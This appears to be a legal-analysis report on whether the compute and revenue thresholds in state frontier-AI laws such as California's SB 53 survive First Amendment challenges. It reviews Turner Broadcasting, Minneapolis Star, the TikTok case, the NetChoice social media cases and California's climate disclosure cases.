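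That last point shows why a special rule for AI developers may be necessary in a way that a special ink tax was not. But it doesn't confine the cases to taxation. Williams applied them to an ownership rule, and judges have since cited them in disputes over social media laws. In the 2025 TikTok case, Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing only for herself, cited *Minneapolis Star* to support heightened scrutiny of laws that disproportionately burden people engaged in expression. Libertarian Guide's *The TikTok Majority Opinion* quotes the passage.

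Replying that the statute is not a tax can also hurt the state, because it gives up the argument, which O'Connor stressed in *Leathers*, that legislatures have especially broad freedom to draw distinctions in tax laws. The state can still cite *Mabee*, which upheld a size exemption in a labor law.

New York is in a weaker position here because its RAISE Act makes large frontier developers pay a share of the new oversight office's operating costs. A challenger could call this a special tax on the biggest speakers in one industry. In *Minneapolis Star*, though, Justice O'Connor distinguished flat taxes on the right to speak from charges related to "the expenses of administering a valid regulatory scheme". New York's fee seems to be the second kind of charge, as long as the office doesn't collect more than it costs to run.

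### "AI developers are not the press"

This reply answers O'Connor's objection to special taxes on the press better than her objection to small groups. The tax objection rests on the role of newspapers in exposing government misconduct. A company that trains a chatbot can argue that it delivers information to the public, as cable operators do, and the Court treated cable as part of the press in much of its operation. But a judge might reasonably hesitate to give a software company the special protection that *Minneapolis Star* gave newspapers.

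In *Leathers*, O'Connor wrote that a tax is suspect if it targets a small group of "speakers", and she did not limit this to journalists. Whether this principle helps an AI developer depends partly on whether training and releasing a model is expression, which is unsettled. If it isn't, the developer can still point to the documents the laws make it publish, but it would then be objecting to compelled speech rather than to a burden on speech it already wanted to make.

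The developer would also have to explain which ideas the law might suppress. A newspaper that pays more for ink may print fewer pages, but a company with more than $500 million in revenue is unlikely to change what its model says about politics because it had to publish a safety framework. The Court did not require proof of such an effect in *Minneapolis Star*, but in *Leathers* it looked for signs that the tax might stifle the exchange of ideas and found none.

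### "Few companies do the risky thing"

The states' best reply is that the group is small because few companies train models at this scale. A safety rule for nuclear reactors also covers very few companies, and nobody takes that as evidence of targeting.

*Minneapolis Star* allows this argument. Justice O'Connor wrote that different treatment suggests a goal of suppressing expression "unless justified by some special characteristic of the press". In *Turner Broadcasting*, the Court gave a similar reason for distinguishing the press-tax cases. It accepted such a justification again in the TikTok case, so even a regulated group of one can be acceptable if the government has a convincing reason for choosing it.

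This reply works best for the compute threshold. All 388 Minnesota newspapers used paper and ink, and the $100,000 exemption separated large users from small ones without marking the start of any danger. California can argue that a model trained with more than 10^26 operations may have dangerous capabilities that smaller models lack. The strength of that argument depends on the evidence for it, since a model just below the threshold may be almost as capable as one just above.

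The revenue threshold is much harder to justify by risk. Suppose two companies train equally capable models with the same amount of computing, and one has $400 million in revenue while the other has $600 million. Both engage in the risky activity, but only the second has to publish a safety framework, and in Illinois only the second must hire an auditor. The state has to justify the difference by what each company can afford or how many people its products reach, and Minnesota made a similar argument about its largest newspapers.

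## What did Turner Broadcasting allow?

The states' main precedent for defending their thresholds is *Turner Broadcasting System v. FCC*, a cable television dispute that reached the Supreme Court twice. In *Turner I* (1994), the Court held that strict scrutiny did not apply to duties that Congress had imposed on cable companies but not on rival media. In *Turner II* (1997), it upheld those duties under intermediate scrutiny. Justice Kennedy, whose later language in *Sorrell* and *Citizens United* helps challengers, wrote the main opinion both times in favor of a law that treated speakers differently.

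### Which cable systems had to carry which stations

In 1992 about 60% of American households had cable. The rest relied on broadcast television, which is free to anyone with an antenna. Broadcast stations depend on advertising, so a station loses much of its income if cable viewers can't see it. Cable operators had reasons to drop these stations, because they competed with the stations for advertisers and many owned stakes in cable channels that could take over the vacant slots. Congress feared that many local stations would shrink or close, and that households without cable would then have less to watch.

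The Cable Television Consumer Protection and Competition Act of 1992 required cable operators to carry local stations. These "must-carry" rules are in Title 47 of the U.S. Code, with one section for commercial stations and another for noncommercial educational (public television) stations. A cable system's obligations depended mainly on how many channels it had.

| Channels on the system | Local commercial stations | Local public stations |
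|---|---|---|
| 12 or fewer | At least 3, with an exemption for some systems that have 300 or fewer subscribers | 1 |
| 13 to 36 | As many as the area has, up to one-third of the channels | 1 to 3 |
| More than 36 | As many as the area has, up to one-third of the channels | Every station that asks, apart from some that duplicate others |

A cable system with 36 channels could be required to carry 12 commercial stations and three public ones, more than 40% of its capacity. If the area had too few full-power commercial stations to fill their share, the operator had to add one or two low-power stations. It had to show each station's complete schedule and could not charge the station for the slot. When there were more commercial stations than slots, the operator could mostly choose which to carry.

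The exemption for small systems was narrow. A system with 300 or fewer subscribers qualified only if it also had 12 or fewer channels and did not drop any broadcast station. The exemption applied only to the duty to carry commercial stations. The section of the U.S. Code on public television has no such exception, so even the smallest system had to carry one public station.

### Why the Court called the rules content-neutral

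Turner Broadcasting, which owned CNN, sued along with other cable programmers and operators. All nine justices agreed that the First Amendment protects both groups, because choosing which programs to carry is a form of speech. They split 5 to 4 over whether the must-carry rules were content-neutral.

Kennedy first explained that Congress had distinguished between speakers by how their programs reached viewers. The number of channels a cable system had to set aside for local stations depended on how many channels it had, so operators could not "avoid or mitigate" their obligations by changing what they showed. An operator that replaced all its movie channels with news would have had to set aside as many as before. A local station qualified because it broadcast over the air, whatever its programs were about.

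Kennedy then considered the law's purpose, since a neutrally worded law can still be meant to promote or suppress particular content. He concluded that Congress wanted to keep free television, "whatever its content", available to households without cable. He treated the Act's praise for local news and educational programs as recognition that broadcasting was worth preserving.

The cable companies relied on *Buckley* to argue that favoring one set of speakers over another always requires strict scrutiny. Kennedy answered that *Buckley*'s rule against muting some speakers to amplify others did not make every speaker-based law suspect. Strict scrutiny applies "when the legislature's speaker preference reflects a content preference", meaning that the legislature favors or burdens speakers because of what they are likely to say. Congress had favored broadcasters because they were losing access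 to viewers.

The companies also cited *Minneapolis Star* and argued that Congress had singled out cable the way Minnesota had singled out newspapers. Kennedy conceded that rules discriminating among media, or among speakers within one medium, "often present serious First Amendment concerns". But he held that strict scrutiny is unnecessary when a special characteristic of the medium justifies the difference.

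Cable's special characteristic was its control of a bottleneck. A home with cable usually had one cable line, and the company that owned the line decided what came through. An operator could "silence the voice of competing speakers with a mere flick of the switch". Even a newspaper with a local monopoly can't stop its readers from picking up another publication. Kennedy saw no sign that other services delivering television, such as microwave systems, had a similar bottleneck or threatened broadcasters, so Congress had a good reason to leave them out.

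Kennedy also distinguished the press-tax cases by stressing, as the Congressional Research Service notes, that the rules reached "almost all cable systems in the country" and not a select few. A tax on eleven publishers gives officials a way to punish particular critics, which is hard to do with a rule that covers nearly every cable system.

### What the Court decided about size

The must-carry rules distinguished between large and small speakers in two ways. The duty to carry stations grew with a cable system's channel capacity, and some very small systems had no duty to carry commercial stations. Kennedy mentioned both features while explaining that the burden did not depend on programming, but he did not separately analyze the 300-subscriber cutoff for the small-system exemption. *Turner I* therefore shows that a neutral law does not become content-based merely because it exempts a few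 tiny speakers or requires more of those with more capacity, but the Court did not hold that every size threshold is neutral.

*Content Neutrality for Kids* reads the decision more generously, as finding that cable's monopoly power justified targeting systems with more than a set number of subscribers. But Kennedy invoked that power to explain why Congress regulated cable and left other media alone. The same power could hardly explain the exemption for smaller systems, because a cable company with 200 subscribers controls its subscribers' only cable line just as completely as one with 200,000.

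The rules might have been harder to defend if Congress had applied them only to the largest companies. According to Kennedy's 1997 opinion, the ten biggest cable companies served nearly 54% of all cable subscribers in 1989. The bottleneck argument would have been equally good for a law limited to those ten. But Kennedy could not have said that such a law reached almost every cable system, and he would have had much more trouble distinguishing it from Minnesota's ink tax.

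The $500 million revenue threshold in the frontier laws looks more like that hypothetical law than the real one, because it exempts all but the largest companies, while Congress exempted only the smallest. The compute threshold is easier to compare with the real must-carry rules if a court treats frontier models as a distinct technology, as cable was, and asks whether the law covers nearly all their developers.

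### O'Connor's dissent

Justice O'Connor wrote the majority opinions in *Minneapolis Star* and *Leathers* but dissented in *Turner I*. O'Connor (1994), in *Turner Broadcasting System Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission*, still agreed that speaker-based restrictions need not face strict scrutiny if they are "genuinely justified without reference to content". The three other dissenters joined that part of her opinion, so no justice thought that a distinction between speakers was enough by itself to require strict scrutiny.

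O'Connor still thought laws that single out particular speakers were dangerous, even if they draw no explicit line between topics, because they lack a political check. When a restriction applies to everyone, many people have a reason to object if it becomes too burdensome, and officials can't easily use it to steer public debate.

She disagreed mainly about what Congress had wanted. The Act's findings mentioned a diversity of views, educational programming, locally originated programs, and local news and public affairs. The operative rules reflected some of the same preferences. For example, when the FCC decided which stations counted as local to a community, it had to consider whether other stations already covered the community's news. Low-power stations qualified partly by meeting local needs for news and information, and the Act covered public stations in a separate section.

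Kennedy thought that Congress, in its findings, had recognized only that broadcasting has some value. O'Connor replied that nobody doubted this and that Congress would not have written so many findings to prove it. The controversial choice, she argued, was to prefer broadcasters to cable channels, and Congress had justified that preference partly by the content of broadcasters' speech. She accepted that the motives were benign, but Arkansas also had benign motives when it exempted religious and sports magazines from its sales tax, and that law was still content-based. She also thought that a legislature could not cure a content-based reason written into a statute by adding a neutral one.

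O'Connor also thought the rules would fail intermediate scrutiny. They took slots from cable channels even when the operator had no wish to harm a broadcaster or the local station would have survived without cable. CNN and C-SPAN could lose their places as easily as an entertainment channel. She would have let Congress subsidize the stations it wanted to protect, or perhaps require operators to open some channels to all programmers through a lottery.

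Justice O'Connor's reading of the findings is at least as natural as Kennedy's, and the close vote in *Turner I* matters to a state that relies on it. Her approach threatens the frontier laws less than must-carry, however, because a finding about the risk of mass casualties doesn't favor one developer's speech over another's. A challenger could point out that SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes giving expert-level help with weapons, which depends partly on what a model tells its users. California could answer that a developer whose model refuses every question about weapons must produce the same documents as one whose model answers them.

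### The evidence in *Turner II*

The 1994 decision decided which test applied but did not uphold the rules. The government still had to show that cable operators would refuse to carry a significant number of stations, that those stations would deteriorate or fail, and that the rules did not burden too much speech. The case went back to the trial court for another 18 months of fact-gathering, which produced tens of thousands of pages of evidence.

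The trial court upheld the rules 2 to 1. Judge Stephen Williams, who had written the opinion striking down the law aimed at Murdoch, dissented because he thought the broadcasting industry was healthy and Congress had less restrictive options.

The Supreme Court affirmed in March 1997, again by 5 to 4. Kennedy asked whether Congress had drawn "reasonable inferences based on substantial evidence", not whether it had been right about the future of broadcasting. Only 1% of communities had more than one cable system, and even there each system usually had a monopoly over its own subscribers. Cable operators' stakes in channels were also growing. Operators had held interests in 38% of cable networks before 1984, but they held interests in 64% of new cable programmers in the late 1980s.

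The burden also turned out to be small. Operators had used spare capacity to meet their obligations 87% of the time, and 94.5% of cable systems had not dropped any program services. The others had dropped an average of 1.22. Nationwide, the rules had added broadcasters to 5,880 channels, and the cable companies conceded that most of those stations would be dropped if the rules ended. Kennedy took this as proof that the burden matched the benefit.

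O'Connor dissented again in *Turner Broadcasting System Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1997). She objected that the majority had counted dropped stations without considering which towns they served, how many other stations viewers there could receive, or whether anyone watched them. Much of the testimony about operators' incentives came from broadcasters and other groups defending the law. The Act already limited how many channels an operator could fill with its own programming. Congress could have tightened that limit if it was worried about operators favoring their own programming.

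Justice Breyer, who cast the fifth vote in 1997, upheld the rules because they preserved a rich mix of free programming, and he declined to rely on the danger of anticompetitive behavior by cable companies. O'Connor pointed out that five justices therefore rejected that danger as a sufficient justification, while five thought the content of broadcast programs mattered to the defense of the law. She concluded that strict scrutiny should have applied. Her dissent did not change the holding, but only four justices fully accepted the competition rationale that had helped make the rules look neutral in 1994.

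### From a medium to a single company

*Turner I* concerned an entire medium, but the Telecommunications Act of 1996, passed soon after, singled out companies by name. It imposed some duties on established local telephone companies generally and others only on the Bell companies, the regional carriers created by AT&T's breakup. One provision limited the Bells' "electronic publishing", which included distributing news articles. In *BellSouth v. FCC* (1998), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected a First Amendment challenge to that provision over one judge's dissent. BellSouth had stressed that the law named its targets, though mainly to support a separate claim that Congress had punished them without a trial.

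The Supreme Court faced a more extreme version of the problem in *TikTok Inc. et al. v. Garland, Attorney General* (2025). The law at issue named TikTok and its Chinese owner, ByteDance, and required ByteDance to sell the app or face a ban. For other apps, Congress created a general procedure that let the President designate an app if a foreign adversary controlled it, it had more than a million monthly users, and it posed a significant threat to national security.

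The Court was not sure that the First Amendment applied. The law regulated who could own TikTok, and the challengers could not name a case in which the Court had treated a rule about corporate control as a direct regulation of expression. But a ban would plainly burden the speech of 170 million American users. The justices admitted that they had never set out a clear framework for deciding when a law about nonexpressive activity needs closer review because it falls disproportionately on speakers. They assumed, without deciding, that this law needed such review. Neither AI developers nor states can therefore cite the decision as a holding on whether such laws trigger First Amendment scrutiny.

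The Court relied heavily on *Turner I* in choosing which test to apply. Kennedy had written about a special characteristic of "the particular medium being regulated". When the Court quoted that passage in 2025, it replaced "medium" with "speaker" in brackets. With that change, a government can justify different treatment by pointing to something distinctive about one company, even if its rivals use the same technology.

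TikTok differed from other platforms in its scale and its exposure to a foreign government. Through the app, China could gather sensitive information about a large share of the American public, which might help it track federal employees or find material for blackmail. This concern was unrelated to the content of the videos, so the Court concluded that "no more than intermediate scrutiny" was appropriate, and the law passed that test. The lower court had assumed that strict scrutiny applied and still upheld the law.

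The government also wanted to stop China from secretly changing which videos Americans saw. This justification was harder to call neutral, and TikTok argued that it was about content. The Court did not decide which test applies when a law has both kinds of justification, because it found that Congress would have passed this one based on concerns about data collection alone. That approach is more forgiving than O'Connor's view that a neutral reason can't rescue a law with a content-based reason on its face, although the Court did not answer her general argument.

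The justices limited the holding in several ways besides warning that other speakers would need their own analysis. Many companies collect and analyze personal data, so that practice alone would not have justified singling TikTok out. The Court decided the case in about a month and warned against drawing broad rules from a rushed decision about new technology. It also gave the government extra deference because the case involved national security and foreign policy.

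The Court also considered the law only as it applied to the parties in the case, so it did not decide whether an exception for apps devoted to product and travel reviews was content-based. It did not evaluate the million-user threshold either, because that threshold applied only to the general procedure. *TikTok* therefore shows that a company's enormous reach can help justify a special rule, but the Court did not decide where a legislature may set a numerical size threshold.

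### What a state would have to show

*Content Neutrality for Kids* found surprisingly little case law or scholarship on what counts as a special characteristic. It observes that in both cases the Court relied on the size of the regulated party and the dangers of concentrated control, over information or over an entire medium. Frontier developers are large, but they do not control a bottleneck as cable operators do. OpenAI, for example, can't keep a rival's chatbot off a customer's laptop. A state would have to identify some other special characteristic of frontier AI.

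The most obvious one is danger. The state would need evidence that models trained with more than 10^26 operations have dangerous capabilities that models trained with less compute lack, or are considerably more likely to have them. It might compare how much models above and below that threshold help with biological weapons, or how far they get in a cyberattack without human direction. Evidence that AI in general is dangerous would not be enough. Kennedy justified the special treatment of cable by comparing it with the media Congress had left alone, and a state would have to compare covered and exempt developers in the same way.

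A state could also argue that frontier developers control the evidence about this danger. Outsiders usually can't learn what a company's safety tests found, or how its staff use an unreleased model, unless the company tells them. This would explain why the states require disclosure, much as cable operators' control of the wire explained why Congress required them to carry other people's programs. But developers of smaller models also know things about them that outsiders don't, so the argument supports the threshold only if there is also evidence that larger models are riskier.

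A challenge to Florida's social media law partly tested this reasoning. The law covers a platform only if, among other conditions, at least 10% of its daily users under 16 average two hours or more a day on it, it uses algorithms to select content, and it has at least one listed "addictive feature". According to *Content Neutrality for Kids*, a federal trial judge relied on *Turner I* and held that the platforms' addictiveness was a special characteristic that justified the definition. He blocked the law anyway because he thought it would probably fail intermediate scrutiny. The Eleventh Circuit let the law take effect during the appeal. Calvert (2026) reports in *Restricting Minors’ Access to Social Media* that this ruling was 2 to 1 and did not finally decide the case.

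Florida's numbers measure heavy use by children, which is close to the harm the state wants to prevent. Training compute is only an input to a model, and the real concern is the model's capabilities, so a state would have to prove that the two are connected, but not that a catastrophe had already happened. In *TikTok*, the challengers argued that China was unlikely to demand users' data from the company because China had better ways to get such information. The Court accepted the government's prediction as a reasonable inference from China's other efforts to collect data on Americans.

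State legislatures may get less deference than Congress, though. Kennedy deferred to Congress partly because it was better equipped than judges to gather evidence and was setting policy for the whole country, and the Court deferred in *TikTok* because of national security. California can hold hearings and commission studies, but it has no special authority over national defense. In *NIFLA*, the Court rejected the state's disclosure rule because the state had shown only hypothetical harm. A state sued over a frontier law should therefore expect to produce test results and expert testimony. *Turner II* suggests that it could add to the legislative record during the lawsuit, as the federal government did.

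The revenue threshold needs a separate justification, because no feature of a large model depends on its owner's sales. A state's best support is the Court's attention to TikTok's 170 million users. A dangerous flaw may do more harm if a developer's products reach more people. Revenue is a sign of reach, but a very rough one, because the threshold also counts affiliates' revenue, and a startup with a popular free model might fall below it.

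The state could also compare the revenue tier to the must-carry rules, which required cable systems with more channels to carry more local stations. Channel capacity directly affected a system's ability to meet that duty, since one with 60 channels had more room for local stations than one with 12. Revenue is connected to the frontier duties mainly through the cost of compliance, and a company's ability to pay that cost is not a special characteristic of frontier AI. A court might accept ability to pay as a sensible reason to spare smaller companies, as Congress spared tiny cable systems, without treating it as the kind of justification Kennedy required for singling out cable.

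Even if a state proved all of this, it would have defended only how its law chooses speakers. Kennedy rejected strict scrutiny in *Turner I* partly because the rules did not make cable operators change their own messages. The operators had to transmit programs that viewers would recognize as someone else's. A frontier developer, by contrast, has to write about its own safety practices on subjects the state selects, so the objection from *Riley* would remain even if the threshold were neutral.

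## How have courts treated size and revenue thresholds in other laws?

In 2022 two federal appeals courts held, in cases about social media, that a law does not get strict scrutiny just because it covers only the largest companies in an industry. The Supreme Court set aside both decisions in 2024 for other reasons, and no appeals court appears to have settled the question since. Judges have ruled on many other laws with size or revenue thresholds, but they have usually decided those cases on other grounds, such as an exemption for news sites or the kind of information a company had to disclose.

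| Law | Size line | What courts did with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Florida S.B. 7072 | Over $100 million in yearly revenue, or at least 100 million monthly users worldwide | Appeals court held that it did not trigger strict scrutiny; Supreme Court vacated the decision |
| Texas H.B. 20 | More than 50 million monthly US users | Trial court treated it as a sign of bias; appeals court accepted it; Supreme Court vacated the decision |
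| Texas H.B. 18 | Exempts small businesses | Appeals court did not reach the constitutional questions |
| California AB 587 | At least $100 million in yearly revenue | Appeals court ruled against part of the law on other grounds |
| California SB 253 and SB 261 | Over $1 billion and over $500 million in yearly revenue | Appeals court decided the case on other grounds |
| New York City calorie rule | Chains with 15 or more locations nationwide | Appeals court upheld the rule without relying on the line |

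### Florida's rule for the biggest platforms

Florida enacted S.B. 7072 in May 2021. Among other things, it prohibited social media platforms from banning political candidates, restricted how they could treat posts by candidates and news organizations, and required them to explain each removal to the user. The law covered platforms that exceeded either a revenue threshold or a user threshold. It originally exempted any company that owned a theme park, but the state repealed that exemption after Disney executives criticized a different Florida law.

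The law's sponsor complained that "big tech oligarchs" were silencing conservatives, and Governor Ron DeSantis spoke of a "radical leftist" narrative. NetChoice and another trade association sued, and a federal trial judge, Robert Hinkle, blocked all the provisions they had challenged. Hinkle found some of them content-based. He also held that the state's hostility to the platforms' supposed politics was enough to subject the law to strict scrutiny "root and branch".

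In *NetChoice, LLC v. Attorney General, State of Florida* (2022), the Eleventh Circuit agreed that most of the provisions were probably unconstitutional but rejected Hinkle's reasoning about the law as a whole. Judge Kevin Newsom wrote that the circuit's precedents did not let a challenger defeat a facially valid law by showing that its sponsors had bad motives. He relied on *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on burning draft cards although some members of Congress had said they wanted to suppress protest. In *Sorrell*, the Court had looked at the purposes Vermont wrote into its formal findings. Florida complained in its findings only that platforms had treated users unfairly, which Judge Newsom thought far less damaging.

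He also wrote that the law's application to only the largest platforms "isn't enough to subject the entire law to strict scrutiny". He acknowledged *Minneapolis Star* and *NIFLA*, but followed *Turner* in holding that a special characteristic of the regulated medium can justify different treatment. Florida might have chosen the largest platforms because of their supposed politics or because of their market power. Without clearer precedent for reading a bad motive into the law, he would not assume the political motive.

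NetChoice had also argued that any speaker-based law gets strict scrutiny. In a footnote, Judge Newsom answered that speaker-based distinctions trigger strict scrutiny "when they indicate underlying content- or viewpoint-based discrimination". He doubted that the speaker-based part of Vermont's law in *Sorrell* would have mattered if the law had not also discriminated by content and viewpoint. He thus applied the narrow reading of *Sorrell* and *Citizens United* to a law with a revenue threshold.

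Florida's threshold was in some ways harder to defend than those in the frontier AI laws. Its backers had announced that they disliked the covered companies' opinions, and the original law exempted a large local employer for no obvious reason. California could argue that if that record did not trigger strict scrutiny, SB 53's should not either.

But Newsom was deciding only whether NetChoice was likely to win, and he described his court's precedents as "sometimes dissonant". He also named market power as a possible justification without asking whether $100 million in revenue was a sensible measure of it. Under *Turner*, a judge might well ask what distinguished a platform with $110 million in revenue from one with $90 million.

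Florida's restrictions on how platforms moderate posts failed even though they avoided strict scrutiny. Newsom applied at least intermediate scrutiny because they limited the platforms' editorial judgment. He doubted that Florida had a substantial interest in making "only large platforms" carry posts by candidates and news organizations, which had many other ways to reach the public. He also rejected Florida's argument that the platforms were so large and important that it could treat them like telephone companies, reasoning that a company that speaks keeps its First Amendment rights even if it "hits it big".

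Florida did better with its disclosure rules, which are closer to the duties in the frontier laws. Newsom applied *Zauderer* and found four of the five rules probably valid. Those four required platforms to publish their moderation standards, announce changes to their rules, show users how many people had viewed their posts, and tell candidates about free advertising they had received.

The fifth rule required a platform to send a user a "thorough rationale" within seven days of removing a post. YouTube had removed more than a billion comments in one quarter, and users could claim up to $100,000 in damages for each violation. Newsom thought this rule was probably too burdensome even under *Zauderer*.

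The judge applied the lenient test even though all five duties fell only on companies above the revenue or user threshold. The decision would be about as close a precedent as a state defending a frontier law could want, but it is no longer in force.

### Texas's 50 million users

Texas's H.B. 20, also from 2021, barred platforms with more than 50 million monthly US users from removing posts because of their viewpoint. It also required disclosures about moderation. Robert Pitman, the federal trial judge who blocked the law, concluded that Texas had set the threshold to reach platforms it considered biased against conservatives. He noted that legislators had rejected an amendment to lower it to 25 million, which was meant to bring in smaller sites popular with conservatives, such as Parler and Gab.

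This example shows how someone could challenge a threshold that doesn't mention any opinion. The challenger would ask which companies a different number would have added or removed, and whether legislators cared about those companies' views. A challenger could ask the same about California's decision to raise SB 53's revenue threshold, but there is no comparable evidence that legislators were protecting developers whose chatbots they agreed with.

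The Fifth Circuit reversed Pitman's decision in September 2022, mainly because it found that H.B. 20 did not regulate the platforms' speech. In its view, removing other people's posts was not speech. The court discussed the user threshold only as part of a fallback argument that the law would be valid even if it did burden speech. It held that Texas could reasonably focus on the largest platforms because of their market dominance and network effects, which make it hard for people to leave a service that everyone they know uses.

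Both appeals courts therefore pointed to market power as the special characteristic that might justify a size threshold. That reasoning would not help California much, because SB 53 is meant to reduce catastrophic risk, which a company can create without a dominant market share.

### What remains after *Moody v. NetChoice*

In July 2024 the Supreme Court vacated (canceled) both appeals court decisions in *Moody v. NetChoice*, so neither ruling on size now binds any court, including trial courts in Florida and Texas.

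The Supreme Court vacated both rulings because it thought neither appeals court had given NetChoice's facial challenges the broad analysis they required, a reason unrelated to size. The Congressional Research Service therefore lists both rulings on size as vacated on other grounds. But the Court did not approve them, and it left open how much scrutiny a law should get because it covers only the biggest platforms.

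The Texas ruling has probably lost more of its persuasive value. The justices specifically rejected the Fifth Circuit's main holding, explaining that choosing which posts to include in a feed is expressive. The fallback argument about size does not depend on that mistake, but a judge may be reluctant to rely on part of an opinion whose central reasoning the Supreme Court has criticized.

*Moody* also suggests that a state that wins the argument over size may still lose if it has a bad reason for its law. Texas said it wanted a better balance of views on the platforms. The Court said this interest could not justify H.B. 20 even under intermediate scrutiny, because a state may not rearrange private speech to suit its own idea of balance. The frontier laws are safer on this point because they aim to prevent deaths from a cyberattack or a biological weapon, not to change which opinions people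 hear.

The Florida ruling has held up better. Judge Newsom based his reading of the speaker-based cases on *Turner* and *Reed*, both still good law, and the Supreme Court took much the same approach in the TikTok case in 2025. A judge who wanted to reach his result could rely on those decisions directly. Courts may still find his opinion persuasive, but a challenger will point out that it is no longer binding on any court.

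### Definitions that depend on content

Most of the recent challenges to coverage definitions have had little to do with size. States have passed many laws to protect children on social media, and those laws need to distinguish social media from the rest of the internet. Challengers argue that the distinctions depend on content. If they do, strict scrutiny would apply without challengers having to rely on *Citizens United*.

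Challengers do best when a state exempts particular subjects. The Virginia court in *NetChoice v. Jones* (2026) objected to exemptions for news, sports and similar content, and trial courts in several other states have ruled the same way. A size threshold avoids this objection because it doesn't depend on subject matter.

Another part of *Jones* is more useful to someone challenging a speaker-based distinction. Virginia also exempted services whose content "is preselected by the provider" rather than created by users, and the judge thought this showed a preference for one kind of speech over the other. On its face, the exemption depends on who chose the material, not its subject. If other courts accept this reasoning, they could treat a state's rule about the source of speech as a rule about its content. Virginia has appealed to the Fourth Circuit.

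Courts disagree about whether a definition that simply describes what social media is makes a law content-based. A federal trial court held that a Utah law was content-based because it separated sites where people interact socially from sites for news, sports, shopping and games. In *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Uthmeier* (2025), the Eleventh Circuit thought a similar definition in Florida's later law on children's accounts was probably content-neutral.

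Ohio's law covered sites that children could reasonably be expected to use, and deciding which sites those were required looking at their content. In *NetChoice v. Yost* (2026), two of the three Sixth Circuit judges concluded that this definition triggered strict scrutiny because it disfavored material that appeals to children and favored news. The court still reversed on other grounds the trial court's decision against Ohio.

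The Ninth Circuit has been more cautious with two California laws, and its views matter most for SB 53. The first law, SB 976, restricts personalized feeds for minors. NetChoice argued that it singled out websites for letting people interact socially, which is close to a complaint that the law favors some speakers over others. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2025), the court held that the definition was content-neutral because the law also covered personalized feeds on other kinds of sites. This gives California some help in arguing that a law aimed at a technology is not necessarily aimed at a message. The decision does not address revenue thresholds, because SB 976 has none.

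The second law is California's children's online design code, which applies to services that children are likely to use. In its 2026 decision, also called *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the Ninth Circuit thought the definition of a covered service might depend on content for some services but not for others. A company might have to review its material to see whether it appealed to children, or it might be covered for reasons unrelated to the material, such as evidence about who its users were. Because NetChoice was challenging the whole law, it had to show how often each situation would arise, and it had not.

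A facial challenge to SB 53's thresholds would have less trouble with that problem, since every developer reaches 10^26 operations in the same way. But the challenger would struggle to show that the threshold depends on the content of speech.

The Ninth Circuit called a law speaker-based in October 2026, in *CA Chamber of Commerce v. Bonta*. Judge Richard Tallman's opinion for the court (2026) upheld an order blocking California's SB 399, which stopped employers from punishing workers who skipped meetings about the employer's political or religious opinions. The law was content-based because it applied only to those two topics, and speaker-based because only the employer's own opinion triggered it. The speaker-based label made little difference, since the choice of topics would have brought strict scrutiny anyway. A developer could cite the case to show that the label still matters in the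 Ninth Circuit, but SB 399's coverage depended on what somebody said.

A challenge to H.B. 18, a Texas children's online safety law, could have led one court to consider both a size exemption and content exemptions. The law exempts small businesses and services that mainly provide news, sports or commerce. Two trade associations challenged the whole law as content-based. The trial judge refused to block all of it because they had not shown that enough of its applications were invalid, but did block a duty to filter harmful material.

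The Fifth Circuit affirmed that part of the order on July 24, 2026. Judge Dana Douglas (2026), in *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Paxton*, wrote that the filtering duty conflicted with Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for what their users post. That conflict decided the associations' appeal, so the court did not reach the constitutional questions, and it has not ruled on the exemption for small businesses.

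### Revenue lines that nobody seems to have fought over

Disclosure laws with revenue thresholds look like the best comparison for SB 53, because large companies have challenged several of them under the First Amendment. However, those companies seldom challenged the thresholds themselves.

The Supreme Court held in *Webster v. Fall* (1925) that a decision is not a precedent on points that nobody raised and the judges did not address. If a court upholds a law with a $1 billion threshold without discussing the threshold, a state can cite the decision as weak evidence that the threshold is not obviously unconstitutional, but not as the court's approval of it.

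The silence may still be evidence of how lawyers see the argument. Trade associations and technology companies can afford good lawyers, who would probably use a promising objection. But they may leave it out because they have a better one, such as the *Riley* argument, which does not depend on who else the law covers.

*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) concerned California's AB 587, which applied to social media companies with at least $100 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. SB 53 has a similar threshold, set at $500 million. AB 587 required companies to report to the state's attorney general twice a year on their terms of service, including whether and how those terms defined categories such as hate speech, extremism, harassment and disinformation. Companies also had to give figures on the posts they had flagged or removed in each category.

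X, formerly Twitter, argued that California was pressuring it to moderate controversial speech. The trial judge applied *Zauderer* and refused to block the law. The Ninth Circuit reversed for the reports on the contested categories. It held that these reports were not commercial speech because they required a company to reveal its views on intensely debated subjects, and that requiring them probably failed strict scrutiny.

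That reasoning did not depend on the revenue threshold. A law requiring the same reports from social media companies of every size would have had the same defect. The threshold also did not help California by making the reporting requirement look like ordinary regulation of big business.

Together, the Florida case and *X Corp.* suggest that what a company must disclose matters more than how large it must be before the duty applies. Both states used a $100 million revenue threshold, but the courts found that Florida could probably require platforms to publish the rules they already applied to users, and that California could not require them to report how they classified hate speech. The comparison is imperfect because different circuits decided the cases and the Florida decision is no longer in force.

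### The climate disclosure laws

The most recent major case involves California's two 2023 climate disclosure laws. SB 253 requires companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions every year. SB 261 requires those with more than $500 million to report every two years on the financial risks they face from climate change. SB 53 uses the same $500 million threshold for large frontier developers.

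SB 253 and SB 261 reach far more companies than the frontier laws do. The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026) reports that the court's opinion put the number at about 1,971 for SB 253 and 2,675 for SB 261. Even a judge worried about laws that target small groups of speakers would have trouble comparing these companies to the eleven publishers in *Minneapolis Star*. The $500 million revenue threshold alone covers thousands of companies, but adding a threshold of 10^26 operations reduces that to perhaps a dozen.

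The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other business groups sued in 2024, arguing that the laws compelled speech, conflicted with the federal Clean Air Act and burdened interstate commerce. On appeal, the Chamber's *Opening Brief Chamber v. Randolph* (2025) argued that both laws failed strict scrutiny and that the required disclosures were not commercial speech. The groups objected to "compelling them to speak the State's preferred views on climate change" in an emergency motion quoted by the Climate Litigation Database's *Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America v. Sanchez*. A company with $5 million in revenue could have made the same objection if the laws had covered it.

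According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the Ninth Circuit's November 9, 2026 ruling divided California's disclosure duties by the kind of information they required.

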